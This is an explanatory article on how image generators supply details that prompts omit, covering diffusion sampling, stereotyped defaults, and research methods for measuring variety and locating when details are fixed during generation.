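# How image generators fill in what a prompt leaves out

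## What does a prompt leave out, and what decides it?

An image generator is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) says the company's products alone generate 4 billion images a week. Nearly all generated images contain things the user didn't ask for, because prompts are short and the generator has to fill the whole frame.

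The prompt "a doctor in a hospital" specifies only an occupation and a place. The picture will also give the doctor a sex, age, skin colour and haircut. It will show the doctor in a white coat or scrubs, in a ward, corridor or operating theatre, alone or beside a patient who looks more or less ill. The signs on the wall will suggest a country, and the equipment will suggest a decade. The picture will be a photograph or a drawing, viewed from a particular height and distance, in particular lighting. The user may not care about any of these details, or may care a great deal about one of them.

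A prompt is underspecified when it leaves open something the finished image must show. An invented detail is anything visible in the image that the prompt neither states nor implies. A default is an invented detail that a model adds to most images of a given thing.

### Why words can omit what pictures must show

Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) observe in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* that texts and pictures both give incomplete information about a scene, but leave out different things. One of their examples is the portrait caption "Michelle LaVaughn Robinson Obama, born 1964, Chicago, Illinois". A portrait can't show the year she was born, but it does show which way she is facing, which the caption doesn't need to mention. An image generator turns text into a picture, so it has to supply the visual details that writers can leave out.

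Writers mostly omit what everybody takes for granted, which Hutchinson and colleagues call unmarked defaults. They don't usually mention that the people in a scene are wearing clothes, that the carpet has a texture or that the light has a source, but a picture needs all three. Other gaps come from general words. "A person with a toy" doesn't specify the toy, but a picture has to show a particular one. Scalar words such as "tall" give no exact measurement, and their meaning depends on the comparison. A tall person in Japan and a tall person in South Africa may differ in height, but the image can show only one height.

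A prompt can imply things it doesn't name. A monkey cutting a cake needs something to cut with, and a wedding seems to need at least two people. More subtly, "A man counting money in a car" mentions no country, but the banknotes, the licence plate and the side the steering wheel is on all depend on one. Camera angle also affects how a subject comes across. Film-makers use low angles to make a subject look powerful, but prompts seldom mention the angle. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that the descriptions in the training data seldom mention it either. Portraits commonly show the sitter's face, and the accompanying text rarely says so.

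Ambiguity is a separate problem from omission, although the two often occur together. "A cat chasing a mouse on a skateboard" is ambiguous because it has several readings, one of which the user presumably meant. "A doctor" has only one reading, but it leaves out the doctor's sex. Studying the prompt more closely won't reveal it, because the user may not have had one in mind.

An image can leave some details out. A figure seen from behind has no visible face, a stick figure has no skin colour, and blur can hide a background. Hutchinson and colleagues list these as ways to keep an image as vague as its prompt. But someone who asks for a photograph of a doctor probably does not want a stick figure, and a doctor seen from behind still has a visible build and hair colour.

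### The image model as a sampler

The image model, a trained network that turns text into a picture, fills the gaps in a prompt. A computer represents an image as an array of numbers. Lu (2026), in *Generative Models*, writes the array's dimensions as height × width × 3, with a red, green and blue value at every point. A 1,024 × 1,024 picture therefore consists of about 3.1 million numbers. The prompt "a doctor in a hospital" rules out almost every combination of those numbers but still leaves more acceptable pictures than anyone could count.

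The usual theory explains this with probability. *Self-Evaluation Unlocks Any-Step Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a generative model as learning a distribution p(x | c), where x is the image and c is a condition such as a text prompt, with training bringing that distribution close to the one in the real data. When the condition is a prompt, this is p(image | prompt), the probability of each possible picture given those words. The prompt makes some pictures more likely than others, and the generator makes an image by drawing one sample at random from the distribution.

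Suppose an image generator shows a man 90% of the time when given the prompt "a doctor in a hospital". A batch of four images will then show only men about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). A user who sees one all-male batch cannot tell whether the true figure is 90%, 99% or 60%.

An image model is trained to approximate the pictures that accompany certain words in its data, which is different from approximating the people who work in hospitals. If stock photographers prefer young doctors with folded arms, the model learns that preference, and training doesn't correct it against records of actual hospital staff. Published examples are also a poor guide to a model's typical output. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) labels many of its sample pictures "Best of 8" or similar, meaning they were selected from several attempts.

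### From noise to picture

Most current generators draw their samples by diffusion, which the *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes as the dominant approach to high-quality image generation. Training begins with a real picture, x₀, and a set of random numbers, ε, of the same size. The software mixes them:

x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean picture, at t = 1 it is pure noise, and in between it is the picture with noise that increases with t. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the caption, which is the text paired with the picture in the training data. It predicts ε − x₀, the direction from the picture to the noise, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction over a very large number of examples.

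Generation runs the same path backwards. The program begins with fresh random values, called the starting noise. The network predicts the direction, the program takes a small step away from the noise, and the cycle repeats. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu, 2026) examined a set-up in which Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium takes 28 such steps. Like many diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end.

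This arithmetic determines the doctor's sex. A network that minimises squared error learns to predict averages. At t = 1 its input is pure noise, so its best prediction points towards the average of all the training pictures that fit the caption, a blur of men and women, wards and corridors. One step in that direction leaves a mixture that still carries the particular pattern of the starting noise, which fits some of the possible pictures slightly better than others. The next prediction is an average weighted towards those pictures. As the steps continue, the average covers fewer and fewer pictures, until it amounts to one. If the program adds no further randomness along the way, as in the Qwen report's procedure, the same prompt and starting noise always produce the same doctor.

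In an example from Yamamoto and colleagues, the prompt "capital letter a" names no colour, and the generated letter was dark green. For their experiments, they had a second model write five questions about each of 500,000 generated images. Three of the five were about details the prompt had not specified.

Generators built into multimodal language models, which handle images as well as text, can work differently. When OpenAI added one to GPT-4o in March 2025, The Verge reported that it was autoregressive, meaning it produced an image in sequence, from left to right and top to bottom, much as a language model produces a sentence. The model samples each new piece from a distribution that depends on the prompt and all the pieces before it. Once a doctor's hair is grey, for example, an old face becomes more probable than a young one. Autoregression and diffusion can also be combined. A diagram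 in one of OpenAI's own sample images shows a language-model-style network passing its output to a diffusion stage, which makes the pixels.

For missing details, the more important difference is in the condition, the c in p(x | c). OpenAI trained the GPT-4o generator jointly on images and text, and the generator draws on the whole conversation and on what the language model has learned from text. After twenty messages about a clinic in Nairobi, "a doctor in a hospital" is the last line of a much longer condition, which leaves fewer details open.

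### The system around the model

People usually use an image model as part of an image system, which also includes a language model that revises the prompt, instructions that the user does not see, and filters. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the language model revises every prompt automatically. In the documentation's example, the user requests a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revised prompt puts the scarf on the otter, which the original left unclear, and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly" and that the style is heartwarming. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a mode that can also search the web and reason about a basic prompt before the system makes the picture.

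Filters remove images but don't add anything to them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a policy check before the request reaches the image model, a monitor that reads all text and image inputs, and a final check on the finished picture. On a test set of prompts written to provoke violations, these checks blocked 21.9% of attempts with the company's Sunburst model. Filters affect ordinary users far less often, but they still keep some generated pictures from being seen.

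An image generator can add details the prompt doesn't specify at four points. During sampling, the starting noise helps determine which of the many pictures that fit the prompt is produced, as do settings such as guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence but usually reduces variety. The model also learns default details from its training data. *GRADE* (2024) suggests that captions reading just "banana" mostly accompany yellow bananas, so a model learns to make bananas yellow even though those captions don't mention the color. Developers can then change which details are likely by tuning the model with a reward model, a second network that scores images and is often trained on people's choices between them. Finally, prompt revision can add a detail to the text before the image model receives it.

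### Harmless, stereotyped and false details

Most invented details do no harm. The *DIMCIM* paper (2025), which presents a method for testing variety, reports that the diffusion model LDM2.1 varies the colour little when a prompt asks for a refrigerator without naming one, although it produces other colours well enough on request. A designer might find the results dull, but they don't give anyone an important false belief about refrigerators.

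Some omissions can lead to stereotyped images. English lets the writer of "a boss addressing workers" leave out the boss's sex, and Hutchinson and colleagues expected a model to rely on correlations in its training data and draw a man. They saw the same risk in "wedding attire displayed on a mannequin", where the output may reflect one sex and Western custom. The stereotype exists only across many pictures, when the boss is nearly always a man. A single picture of a male boss is not wrong, since many bosses are men.

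A checker can find a false detail in a single picture if the prompt refers to something about which there are facts. Hutchinson and colleagues give the prompt "a photo of a non-venomous Australian spider". If the model draws a venomous species, the picture is factually wrong, and a reader who trusts it might pick up a venomous spider. Similarly, gas lamps in a 17th-century street are an anachronism, an object shown in a period to which it does not belong, even if they appear in only one image. A checker needs knowledge from outside both the prompt and the picture to catch such errors.

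The same detail can be fine under one prompt and false under another. A mixed group of men and women of several ethnicities is a sensible answer to "a team of doctors", but it misrepresents the signers of the American Declaration of Independence, who were all white men. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025), which tested models and correction methods available by mid-2025, found that most models drew too narrow a range of people when the prompt did not specify whom to show. Diversity interventions, which are instructions or tuning steps that vary the people shown, widened the range but often put implausible people into historically or culturally specific scenes. Google's Gemini became notorious for this fault in February 2024.

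### Is an invented detail a hallucination?

In work on language models, "hallucination" commonly means content that comes from a model's prior knowledge or biases and has no basis in the input. Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, proposed extending the term to image generators. They observe that existing tests check whether the things in the prompt appear in the picture, and so measure only a lower bound on performance. They also want an upper bound that measures what the picture contains beyond the prompt. If a prompt mentions an object without attributes, and the image gives it an attribute that the prompt does not imply, they call this an "attribute hallucination". Their examples include a doctor consistently shown as a man in a white coat and a wedding cake that is always tall, tiered and white. They define object and relation hallucinations similarly.

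If a generator draws every doctor as a man, a test that checks only whether the image contains a doctor and a hospital won't detect it.

The word "hallucination" is more questionable, partly because it already has a narrower use in the field. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (2025) uses it for mismatches between text and image, such as when the text places one object "to the right of" another but the image shows it on the left. By that definition, the male doctor is not a hallucination, because he contradicts nothing in the prompt.

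A deeper objection is that a model does not err merely by making a choice it has to make. Every realistic picture of "a doctor" shows some build and some apparent age, and the prompt implies neither. Under the proposed definition, every such picture therefore contains a hallucination, and a woman in green scrubs counts against the model exactly as much as a man in a white coat. The definition for objects is even stricter, since it makes no exception for things the prompt implies, so the monkey's cake knife would count too. Kasaei and Rohban complain that models fail to stay neutral, but no build is neutral for a doctor. They partly concede the point for relations, where they describe a man and a dog who are always joined by a leash as "not errors per se, but overlearned associations".

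That phrase is better than the formal definition, which applies to one image at a time. Most of their examples depend on "consistently", "always" or "often", so they are concerned about repetition across many images.

Developers expect some invention but try to limit it. The rewriting instructions published with the image model *Lens* (2026) permit "reasonable visual details" that fit the user's description, but forbid "hidden facts" and backstory. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) includes rules for a dataset whose prompts should lead the model to draw something they don't state. The rules reject any item whose intended picture conflicts with the prompt or introduces a culture or era that the prompt doesn't mention.

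Those limits would rule out an anachronism more readily than a stereotype. A picture of a male doctor fits the prompt, adds no backstory and breaks none of the rules, and this would be true of each picture even if a hundred in a row showed male doctors.

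## How can we measure the details a model supplies?

A default shows up only across many pictures, so measuring one requires generating many and counting. Researchers usually write a prompt that names a thing but omits one of its attributes, such as "a cookie in a bakery", which doesn't specify the cookie's shape. They run the prompt through the image model many times, each time from different starting noise. A second model then labels the pictures by visual question answering (VQA), in which it receives each picture with a question, such as "What shape is the cookie?", and returns an answer. The researchers then study how the answers are distributed.

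### GRADE, step by step

*GRADE* applies this method to 100 everyday concepts, including cookies, suitcases, umbrellas and detectives. For each concept, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o writes three prompts with a familiar setting, such as a cookie during Christmas festivities, and three with an odd one, such as a cookie in a volcano crater. If the cookies are round in both settings, the roundness is tied to the word "cookie" rather than to the setting.

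The image model draws 100 pictures for each prompt, or 600 per concept. GPT-4o also writes roughly four questions per concept, each with a list of possible answers. For a teapot's shape, the list is rectangular, spherical, oval, round, square and cylindrical. GPT-4o then looks at every picture and picks an answer from the list, or "none of the above" if nothing fits or the teapot is missing. The procedure drops the "none of the above" cases and calculates each answer's share of the rest.

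The last step turns the proportions into a score, using entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) · log₂ p(v)

normalized entropy = H / log₂ K

Here p(v) is the share of pictures with answer v, and K is the number of answers on the list. Entropy measures how unpredictable the next answer is. It is 0 when every picture has the same answer and reaches its maximum, log₂ K, when all K answers are equally common. Dividing by that maximum puts every score between 0 and 1.

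Suppose a model draws 98% of its cookies round and 2% square, and the list has four shapes. Then the entropy is H = 0.98 × 0.029 + 0.02 × 5.64, or about 0.14. Dividing by log₂ 4, which is 2, gives a score of about 0.07. A model that drew half its cookies round and half square would score only 0.5, because two of the four shapes never appear.

The score depends on the length of the list. If 98% of the cookies are round, they would score 0.14 on a list of two shapes and 0.04 on a list of ten. This makes it risky to compare the score for cookie shape with the score for umbrella colour. Comparing two models is safer, because both are scored on the same lists.

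### Twelve models and 720,000 images

*GRADE* tested 12 models from the DeepFloyd, Stable Diffusion (SD) and FLUX families, all released between 2022 and 2024, using 60,000 images from each model. The table shows six of the models. The last column shows how many of the 405 concept-attribute pairs had a "default", meaning an answer that accounts for at least 80% of the pictures.

| Model | Score across six prompts | Average score for a single prompt | Pairs with a default |
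|---|---|---|---|
| SD-1.4 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 40% |
| DeepFloyd-XL | 0.61 | 0.46 | 40% |
| SDXL | 0.59 | 0.46 | 44% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.52 | 0.36 | 50% |
| SD-3 (2B) | 0.47 | 0.34 | 56% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.47 | 0.32 | 56% |

All the models scored between 0.47 and 0.64. Scores for a single prompt were lower throughout, so part of the variety in the first column comes from changing the setting. Someone who reruns one prompt will see less variety.

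Scores for individual attributes cluster near 0 and near 1, which the averages don't show. FLUX.1-dev spread the locations of neon signs at a retro diner almost evenly (0.99) and varied the colours of cars in a dealership (0.78). But every rug it drew at a palace had a pattern (0), and its princesses at a children's party were consistently white and wore a dress and a tiara.

Between 76% and 90% of concepts had at least one default, depending on the model. SDXL drew a detective as a man 99.6% of the time. Every tie from SD-3 was a necktie, and every clock from FLUX.1-schnell was analogue. Counting defaults and averaging entropy can give different impressions of the same pictures. If 80% of suitcases are hard-shelled and 20% are soft, the hard shell counts as a default, but the normalized entropy is 0.72, higher than any model's average.

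### Larger models, less variety

Among the 12 models, larger ones tended to produce less varied pictures (correlation −0.70, or −0.84 using ranks). Variety also rose with the share of "none of the above" answers (correlation 0.80). In a sample of those answers, 80% came from pictures that lacked the requested object, so the models that followed prompts better tended to vary their pictures less.

*GRADE* warns against reading these correlations as causes, since 12 models is a small sample and the models differ in training data and architecture. The warning is justified because the larger models are mostly the newer ones, so the correlation with size could reflect anything else that developers changed between 2022 and 2024. SDXL-Turbo, a version of SDXL retrained to work in fewer steps, is no larger than SDXL, yet it scores 0.52 and SDXL scores 0.59.

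*DIMCIM* found a similar trend with different prompts and a different score. For a prompt such as "A table in a living room", it has a VQA model estimate the probability that each picture shows a wooden table, a glass table and so on. It then measures how much the average for each material differs from the others. On a scale where 1 means perfect balance, the score fell slightly, from 0.815 for LDM2.1 (1.5 billion parameters) to 0.785 for FLUX.1-dev (12 billion).

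*DIMCIM* also requests the missing variants by name, which separates what a model draws by default from what it can draw when asked. LDM2.1, for example, seldom varied the colour of refrigerators unless the prompt asked for it. Overall, the two larger models handled such requests better than the smaller ones. Occasionally, a model drew a variant by default but had trouble drawing it on request, as LDM3.5L did with birds with closed wings.

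### Measures that name no attribute

Older measures of variety use a feature extractor, a network that reduces each picture to a list of numbers, and compare those lists rather than shapes or materials. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far the numbers for a generated set are from those for a set of real pictures, combining realism and variety in one score. Recall estimates how much of the real set's range the generated set covers. Both need a varied set of real pictures, which is hard to obtain for every kind of cookie.

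*GRADE* tested whether FID and recall track attributes by replacing its entropy score with a measure of distance from real pictures and comparing that distance with both metrics on 50 pairs of concept and attribute. With features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, the correlation with FID was between 0 and 0.12, and with recall between −0.15 and −0.20. In one case, nearly all the picnic baskets were wicker in both the real and the generated set, but the sets scored as very different on FID and recall. Both metrics also respond to backgrounds, lighting and framing, so the result isn't necessarily wrong, but a good FID is poor evidence about a single attribute such as a basket's material.

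The Vendi Score needs no reference set. A program calculates the similarity between every pair of n pictures, arranges the results in an n × n table and divides by n. If λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of that table, the score is

exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score is the effective number of different pictures in a set. Ten identical pictures score 1, and ten with nothing in common score 10. The score doesn't show how the pictures differ, so a hundred pictures of round cookies might score well only because each plate is different.

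People also have trouble judging diversity when no attribute is specified. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) showed raters two sets of pictures and asked which was more diverse. Without a named attribute, raters gave the intended answer 30% of the time for sets of four and 27% for sets of eight, about the same as guessing. Naming the attribute raised these figures to 82.5% and 53.3%. For sets of eight, asking raters to first count the different kinds in each set raised the figure to 77.9%. The low scores without a named attribute are partly due to the test's design, because the intended answer depended on an attribute the raters weren't told. But asking about "diversity" alone evidently didn't lead them to it.

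The Vendi Score matched the raters' judgments on about 65% of the pairs where they saw a difference, and on about 80% where their counts differed by more than four. Random guessing would match on 50%.

The same study offers some evidence against the idea that newer models produce less varied images. In its human comparisons, no model significantly beat Imagen 3 or Flux 1.1, while the older Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 beat none of the other models. But the study did not include the early Stable Diffusion models that scored highest in *GRADE*, so both results can be true. Three of the five models were Google's, and most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind.

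### Letting a program choose the questions

Early studies of bias measured a few attributes chosen in advance, usually sex, age and skin colour. Open-ended bias detectors use a language model to choose the attributes. In *OpenBias* (2024), the language model reads a collection of captions and proposes possible biases, with a list of answers for each. A visual question answering (VQA) model then labels the generated pictures.

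In *TIBET* (Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3 takes a prompt, suggests attributes that might be biased, and writes counterfactual prompts, which are versions of the original with one detail filled in. The image model generates 48 images for each prompt, and a visual question answering model describes them. The program then measures how much the descriptions for the original prompt overlap with those for each counterfactual, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a complete match. If the original resembles one version much more than the rest, the model has a bias in that direction. For "a philosopher", Stable Diffusion 2.1 mostly produced Greek philosophers. Across 11 occupations, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an average overlap of 0.56 with the male versions and 0.44 with the female ones, compared with 0.52 and 0.48 for version 2.1.

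To check GPT-3's suggestions, Chinchure and colleagues showed people 100 prompts with ten candidate attributes each. People agreed with 90% of the attributes GPT-3 had proposed. But GPT-3 had proposed only 54% of the attributes that people picked, though 87% of common social ones such as gender, so a language model is a better source of well-known stereotypes than of other attributes.

*MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) also searches for prompts that give narrow results. It starts with 15 short prompts from a language model and generates 15 pictures for each. It keeps the five prompts with the narrowest results, writes two variations on each, adds five new prompts and repeats. To score a prompt, the language model writes 15 more specific versions of it. CLIP then measures how well each version matches each picture, and a version that matches none of them counts as a gap.

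The search found patterns that few people would think to list. FLUX.1-schnell always set a playing dog on grass, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 always showed violets in close-up. The most common gaps concerned the setting, whereas most of the published examples of *GRADE*'s questions are about the object itself. Cohen and colleagues also show that *OpenBias* can generate unsuitable questions. For "The person is holding a hotdog with onions on it", it generated questions about the person's gender, age and activity, which have no answer when the picture shows no person. *AutoDebias* (2025) also criticises *OpenBias* for relying on set categories. Its alternative, a vision-language model that can name any bias, detected general biases with 98.7% accuracy, but on pictures that people had selected to exclude ambiguous cases.

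Cohen and colleagues ranked four models by average score. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was the least biased, followed by versions 2.1 and 3, and then FLUX.1-schnell. *GRADE* also places the two older models well above the two newer ones, although Cohen and colleagues did not use VQA.

### One picture for many prompts

All these methods look for sameness within one prompt or concept. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) looked for pictures that the commercial generator Midjourney repeats across unrelated prompts. These "default images" are whole pictures rather than single details like the roundness of a cookie.

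Researchers began with 130 prompts that Midjourney was unlikely to recognise, including invented names, misspelt words, web addresses and words in Finnish and Tagalog. Ten pictures, or default images, appeared repeatedly. One, which they named "Lady-Birdhead", is a portrait of a woman with a bird in place of a hat. However, all 520 images in this test started from the same noise. When the researchers changed the noise, the same prompt gave different pictures that shared only some motifs. Adding words that Midjourney did recognise usually made the default image disappear.

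For a larger test, researchers collected 757,728 images that Midjourney users had made from 189,432 short prompts between July 2022 and March 2025. A program grouped the images that looked alike, then discarded any group whose prompts shared too many words or were too close in meaning. That left 4,715 groups containing 36,243 images, just under 5% of the collection. Recurring images included towns on floating islands and a person walking up an endless staircase.

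Simonen and colleagues caution that this percentage doesn't measure how common default images are on Midjourney. They kept only prompts of up to 25 characters, which are the most likely to confuse the model, and they set the thresholds for grouping partly by inspecting the results. They found none of the ten pictures from the first test in the larger collection, which they attribute to the random starting noise behind most users' images.

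*GRADE* would miss this kind of repetition. If a misspelt "tractor" produces a floating town, the picture contains no tractor, so the labelling step returns "none of the above" and the procedure drops the picture.

### How labelling errors change a score

The labelling model's mistakes affect every method that relies on VQA. To check GPT-4o, *GRADE* had three people label each of 1,000 images from the 12 models. GPT-4o agreed with the majority 90.2% of the time. Answers missing from the lists were a minor problem, accounting for only three of the 115 images in the "none of the above" category. The researchers also checked the lists for synonyms, although the published answers for the shape of a bin still include both "circular" and "round".

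An agreement rate of 90% is good for a single picture, but random labelling errors can make a very uniform set look much more varied than it is. Suppose a model draws only round cookies, and the labelling model mislabels one in ten, dividing its mistakes equally among three other shapes. The measured score would be 0.31 instead of the true score of 0.

Labeling errors may also distort comparisons between models. In a second check, on the shape of 1,800 cakes, GPT-4o matched the human majority for 99.5% of SDXL-Turbo's pictures but only 88% of SD-1.4's. Noise in the labels could explain some of SD-1.4's higher score, but probably not all of it, because Cohen and colleagues found the older Stable Diffusion models more varied without using VQA labels.

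Chinchure and colleagues estimated that their visual question answering model, MiniGPT-v2, was wrong 18% of the time. They simulated errors at that rate and found that their overlap score changed by 4.7% and their overall bias score by 13.1%. The simulation assumed that errors in different images were independent. In practice, a model may repeat the same error across images, for example by labelling everyone with long hair a woman. Using more images would reduce the effect of random errors but not of a repeated error like this.

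### Varied compared with what?

A perfect score in *GRADE* requires every answer on the list to be equally common. The model would have to draw as many sloth bears as grizzlies for "What species of bear is depicted in the image?" and show half the cakes eaten for "Is the cake eaten?" Users generally don't want such even splits, so a low score alone doesn't show that something is wrong. *OpenBias* also treats an even spread as unbiased.

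Real-world frequencies are another possible target. Cohen and colleagues compared their bias ranking of occupations with US labour statistics on the gender imbalance in each. The rank correlation was 0.72, against 0.64 for *OpenBias*. This shows that the score reflects known imbalances, but not whether a generator should reproduce them. Most attributes, such as the shape of a cookie, have no such statistics.

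The target could also be whatever range of pictures people expect from a prompt. Cohen and colleagues call this distribution "fundamentally unobservable" and use a language model's variations on the prompt as a substitute. They acknowledge that the language model may be biased too. *DIMCIM* avoids part of the problem by leaving people out of its prompts, because it does not take a position on how varied the people in pictures should be.

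An entropy score also doesn't adjust to the prompt. An even split between men and women would score as high for the signers of the Declaration of Independence as for "a doctor", even though all the signers were men.

### Current models

The newest models in *GRADE* date from 2024, and major benchmarks from 2026 measure something else. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators rated 18 models on quality, aesthetics, alignment with the prompt, real-world fidelity and creative generation, and GPT Image 2 came first. *GenOlympiad* (2026) tests whether models such as GPT-Image-2.5, Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 5.0 Pro can follow difficult instructions.

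Current work on variety mostly uses models that researchers can run and modify. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) addresses the loss of variety in FLUX and Qwen-Image with a method that produces a wider range of layouts and colours while following prompts almost as well. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) measures variety as the average difference between pairs of pictures, using three sets of image features. Like the Vendi Score, this measure shows that pictures differ, but not whether the difference is in the doctor's sex or the wallpaper.

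Labelling images from the newest models would be fairly cheap. *GRADE* puts the cost at about 75 cents for each pair of concept and attribute, or roughly $300 per model for all 405 pairs, not counting the cost of making the images. Interpreting the results would be harder, because a commercial product may revise the prompt before the image model receives it. In *GenOlympiad*, GPT-Image-2.5's strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts. Rewriting could also change the details a product supplies, so a count of male doctors in its images may reflect the rewriter as much as the image model.

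## When during generation are the missing details settled?

Counting details in finished pictures shows which ones a model produces most often, but not when a detail becomes fixed in a particular picture. To find that moment, researchers vary the starting noise, switch the prompt partway through generation, or read the network's internal values before the picture is recognisable. These methods can produce different results for the same detail.

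### What the starting noise determines

The program generates the starting noise from a number called a seed. Unless the program adds more randomness later, the starting noise in one sense settles the doctor's sex before the first step, because some starting noises lead to a male doctor and others to a female one. If 70% of a model's doctors are men, 70% of random starting noises lead to a man.

The noise also affects where things go. In *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024), researchers gave Stable Diffusion prompts with several objects and mapped where each seed tended to put them. Seed 50 usually placed the objects side by side on a diagonal near the centre, and 14 of its 16 pictures matched their prompts. With seed 23, objects were often tiny or missing, and only 3 pictures matched. Sixteen is a small sample, but the same tendencies appeared under different prompts, which suggests that the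 noise causes them. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) describes earlier work that edited pictures by replacing patches of the starting noise, since some patches are more likely than others to become particular things.

An ideal network would predict the same blurred average from any pure noise, but trained networks do not. According to *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026), a diffusion model's prediction at the first step already indicates the layout, dominant colours and position of objects. The paper's method uses these first predictions to adjust a batch of starting noises so that the finished pictures differ more from one another.

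### Why layout comes before detail

Noise hides small features more thoroughly than large ones. In the set-up that Yamamoto and colleagues studied, t is 0.913 at step 6 of 28, so the mixture (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε is still more than 91% noise. Suppose a window is one unit brighter than the wall beside it, and the noise ε has a standard deviation of one unit. The mixture reduces the difference in brightness to 0.087, while the noise at any single point has a standard deviation of 0.913, which hides the difference. Averaging over a block of 32 × 32 points leaves the difference at 0.087 but divides the noise by 32, to about 0.029. At this stage the network can therefore detect a bright area on the left, but not the weave of a coat.

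When the program generates a new picture, there is no real picture under the noise. The network still responds to broad patterns in the noise as if they were traces of one, and each step strengthens them. As the noise decreases, smaller features become distinguishable, and later steps strengthen those too. A pale block in the middle of the frame can become a coat, and later steps can give it a collar, then buttons, then a weave.

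### Switching the prompt partway

Once a detail is fixed, changing the prompt should no longer affect it. Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, using Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, PixArt-alpha and FLUX.1-dev. They started with a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person" and switched to "a realistic photo of an old person" at a chosen step. A visual question answering model checked whether the finished picture showed an old person. They repeated this at different steps and with several seeds, for about 800 combinations of detail and setting. They replaced any starting noise that would have produced the detail even without the switch.

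Style, weather, season, time of day and colour changed only when the switch came early. Age and sex could usually still be changed until the middle of the process, and accessories until somewhat later. On a scale that falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, a switch that added an accessory still worked half the time at 0.53 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and at 0.41 in SDXL. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev generally fixed details earlier than the other three models.

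How late the switch could come also depended on the setting. In SDXL, a fairly late switch could still put scrubs on someone in a hospital, but putting them on someone in a street required an earlier one. Female football players and male cashiers also required earlier switches than the more usual combinations. By the middle of the process, a half-formed football pitch apparently makes a male player so likely that the word "female" may no longer produce a woman.

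This experiment measures how late in generation an explicit instruction can still override the course taken so far. Without the switch, the person's age might have been predictable much earlier.

### Reading details from the network's activations

Yamamoto and colleagues tried to predict the details of a picture without disturbing its generation. In November 2026 they presented the Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle (DAO), a language model that answers questions about the final picture. It bases its answers on the image model's activations, the numbers its layers produce at each step.

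Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has 24 blocks of layers. The researchers recorded the output of blocks 8, 14 and 20. Each output consists of 1,024 lists of numbers, one for each patch of the picture. A small network condenses one block's output into 64 lists. These go into the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in place of words, followed by a question such as "What is the person wearing?" Training adjusts both the small network and the language model until the answers match the finished pictures. The researchers trained separate DAOs for steps 6, 13 and 21, each on about 2.5 million questions and answers.

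The test used 1,000 new prompts, with 3,000 questions about details the prompts left out and 3,000 about details they stated. To remove easy questions, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna guess each answer from the question alone, and dropped those it got right with enough confidence. For comparison, they showed the half-finished image to Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a model that takes images as input, and asked it the same questions. The half-finished image was the network's current prediction of the final picture, decoded into pixels.

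The table shows accuracy at step 6, with Gemini 3.8 Flash judging the answers.

| Basis for the answer | Details absent from the prompt | Details stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Activations (DAO) | 66.6% | 55.3% |
| Half-finished image | 43.5% | 24.0% |
| Activations from a different generation | 37.5% | 22.2% |
| Question alone | 35.9% | 12.2% |

Even after the filtering, about a third of the questions about absent details could be answered correctly from the question text alone. The activations raised accuracy by roughly 31 percentage points, and the half-finished image raised it by about 8. DAO also did better at steps 13 and 21, and it kept its lead on absent details when the vision model received the prompt as well as the image. The comparison somewhat favours DAO, which had trained on this exact task, while the vision model had not. Still, at step 6 the activations clearly contain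 information about details that are blurred or missing in the half-finished image.

Accuracy on details the prompt left out tended to rise as generation went on. It rose least for lighting, viewpoint, and the placement and presence of objects. Yamamoto and colleagues take this as a sign that the image model establishes these early. It rose most for textures, exact types of object, clothing, hair and colours. Accuracy on colour and material improved mainly between steps 6 and 13, and accuracy on the number of objects mainly between steps 13 and 21.

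A further analysis ranked the image model's components by their influence on DAO's answers. The influence that came through the prompt's words shrank at later steps. This may mean that the model then relies less on the prompt and more on the picture it has already formed.

The study covers one image model and one training run per step, and two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did all the judging. They agreed on about 90% of DAO's answers about absent details at step 6. Yamamoto and colleagues mention a parallel study from October 2026, in which Dahary and colleagues used pictures that each showed one person. It also found substantial information about the final picture at early steps, in the activations attached to the prompt's words.

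### Why unreadable does not mean undecided

When DAO answers correctly at step 6, information about the detail must be present in the activations. When it fails, the information may be absent, or DAO may be unable to extract it. Yamamoto and colleagues say their test cannot distinguish these cases.

If the sampler adds no randomness, the picture at every step already determines the final image. For example, running the remaining 22 steps from the half-noisy picture at step 6 always gives the same coat texture. The texture is hard to read from the activations at step 6 because it depends on a long calculation that a quick reading may not reproduce. Condensing 1,024 lists to 64 may also lose information about small areas.

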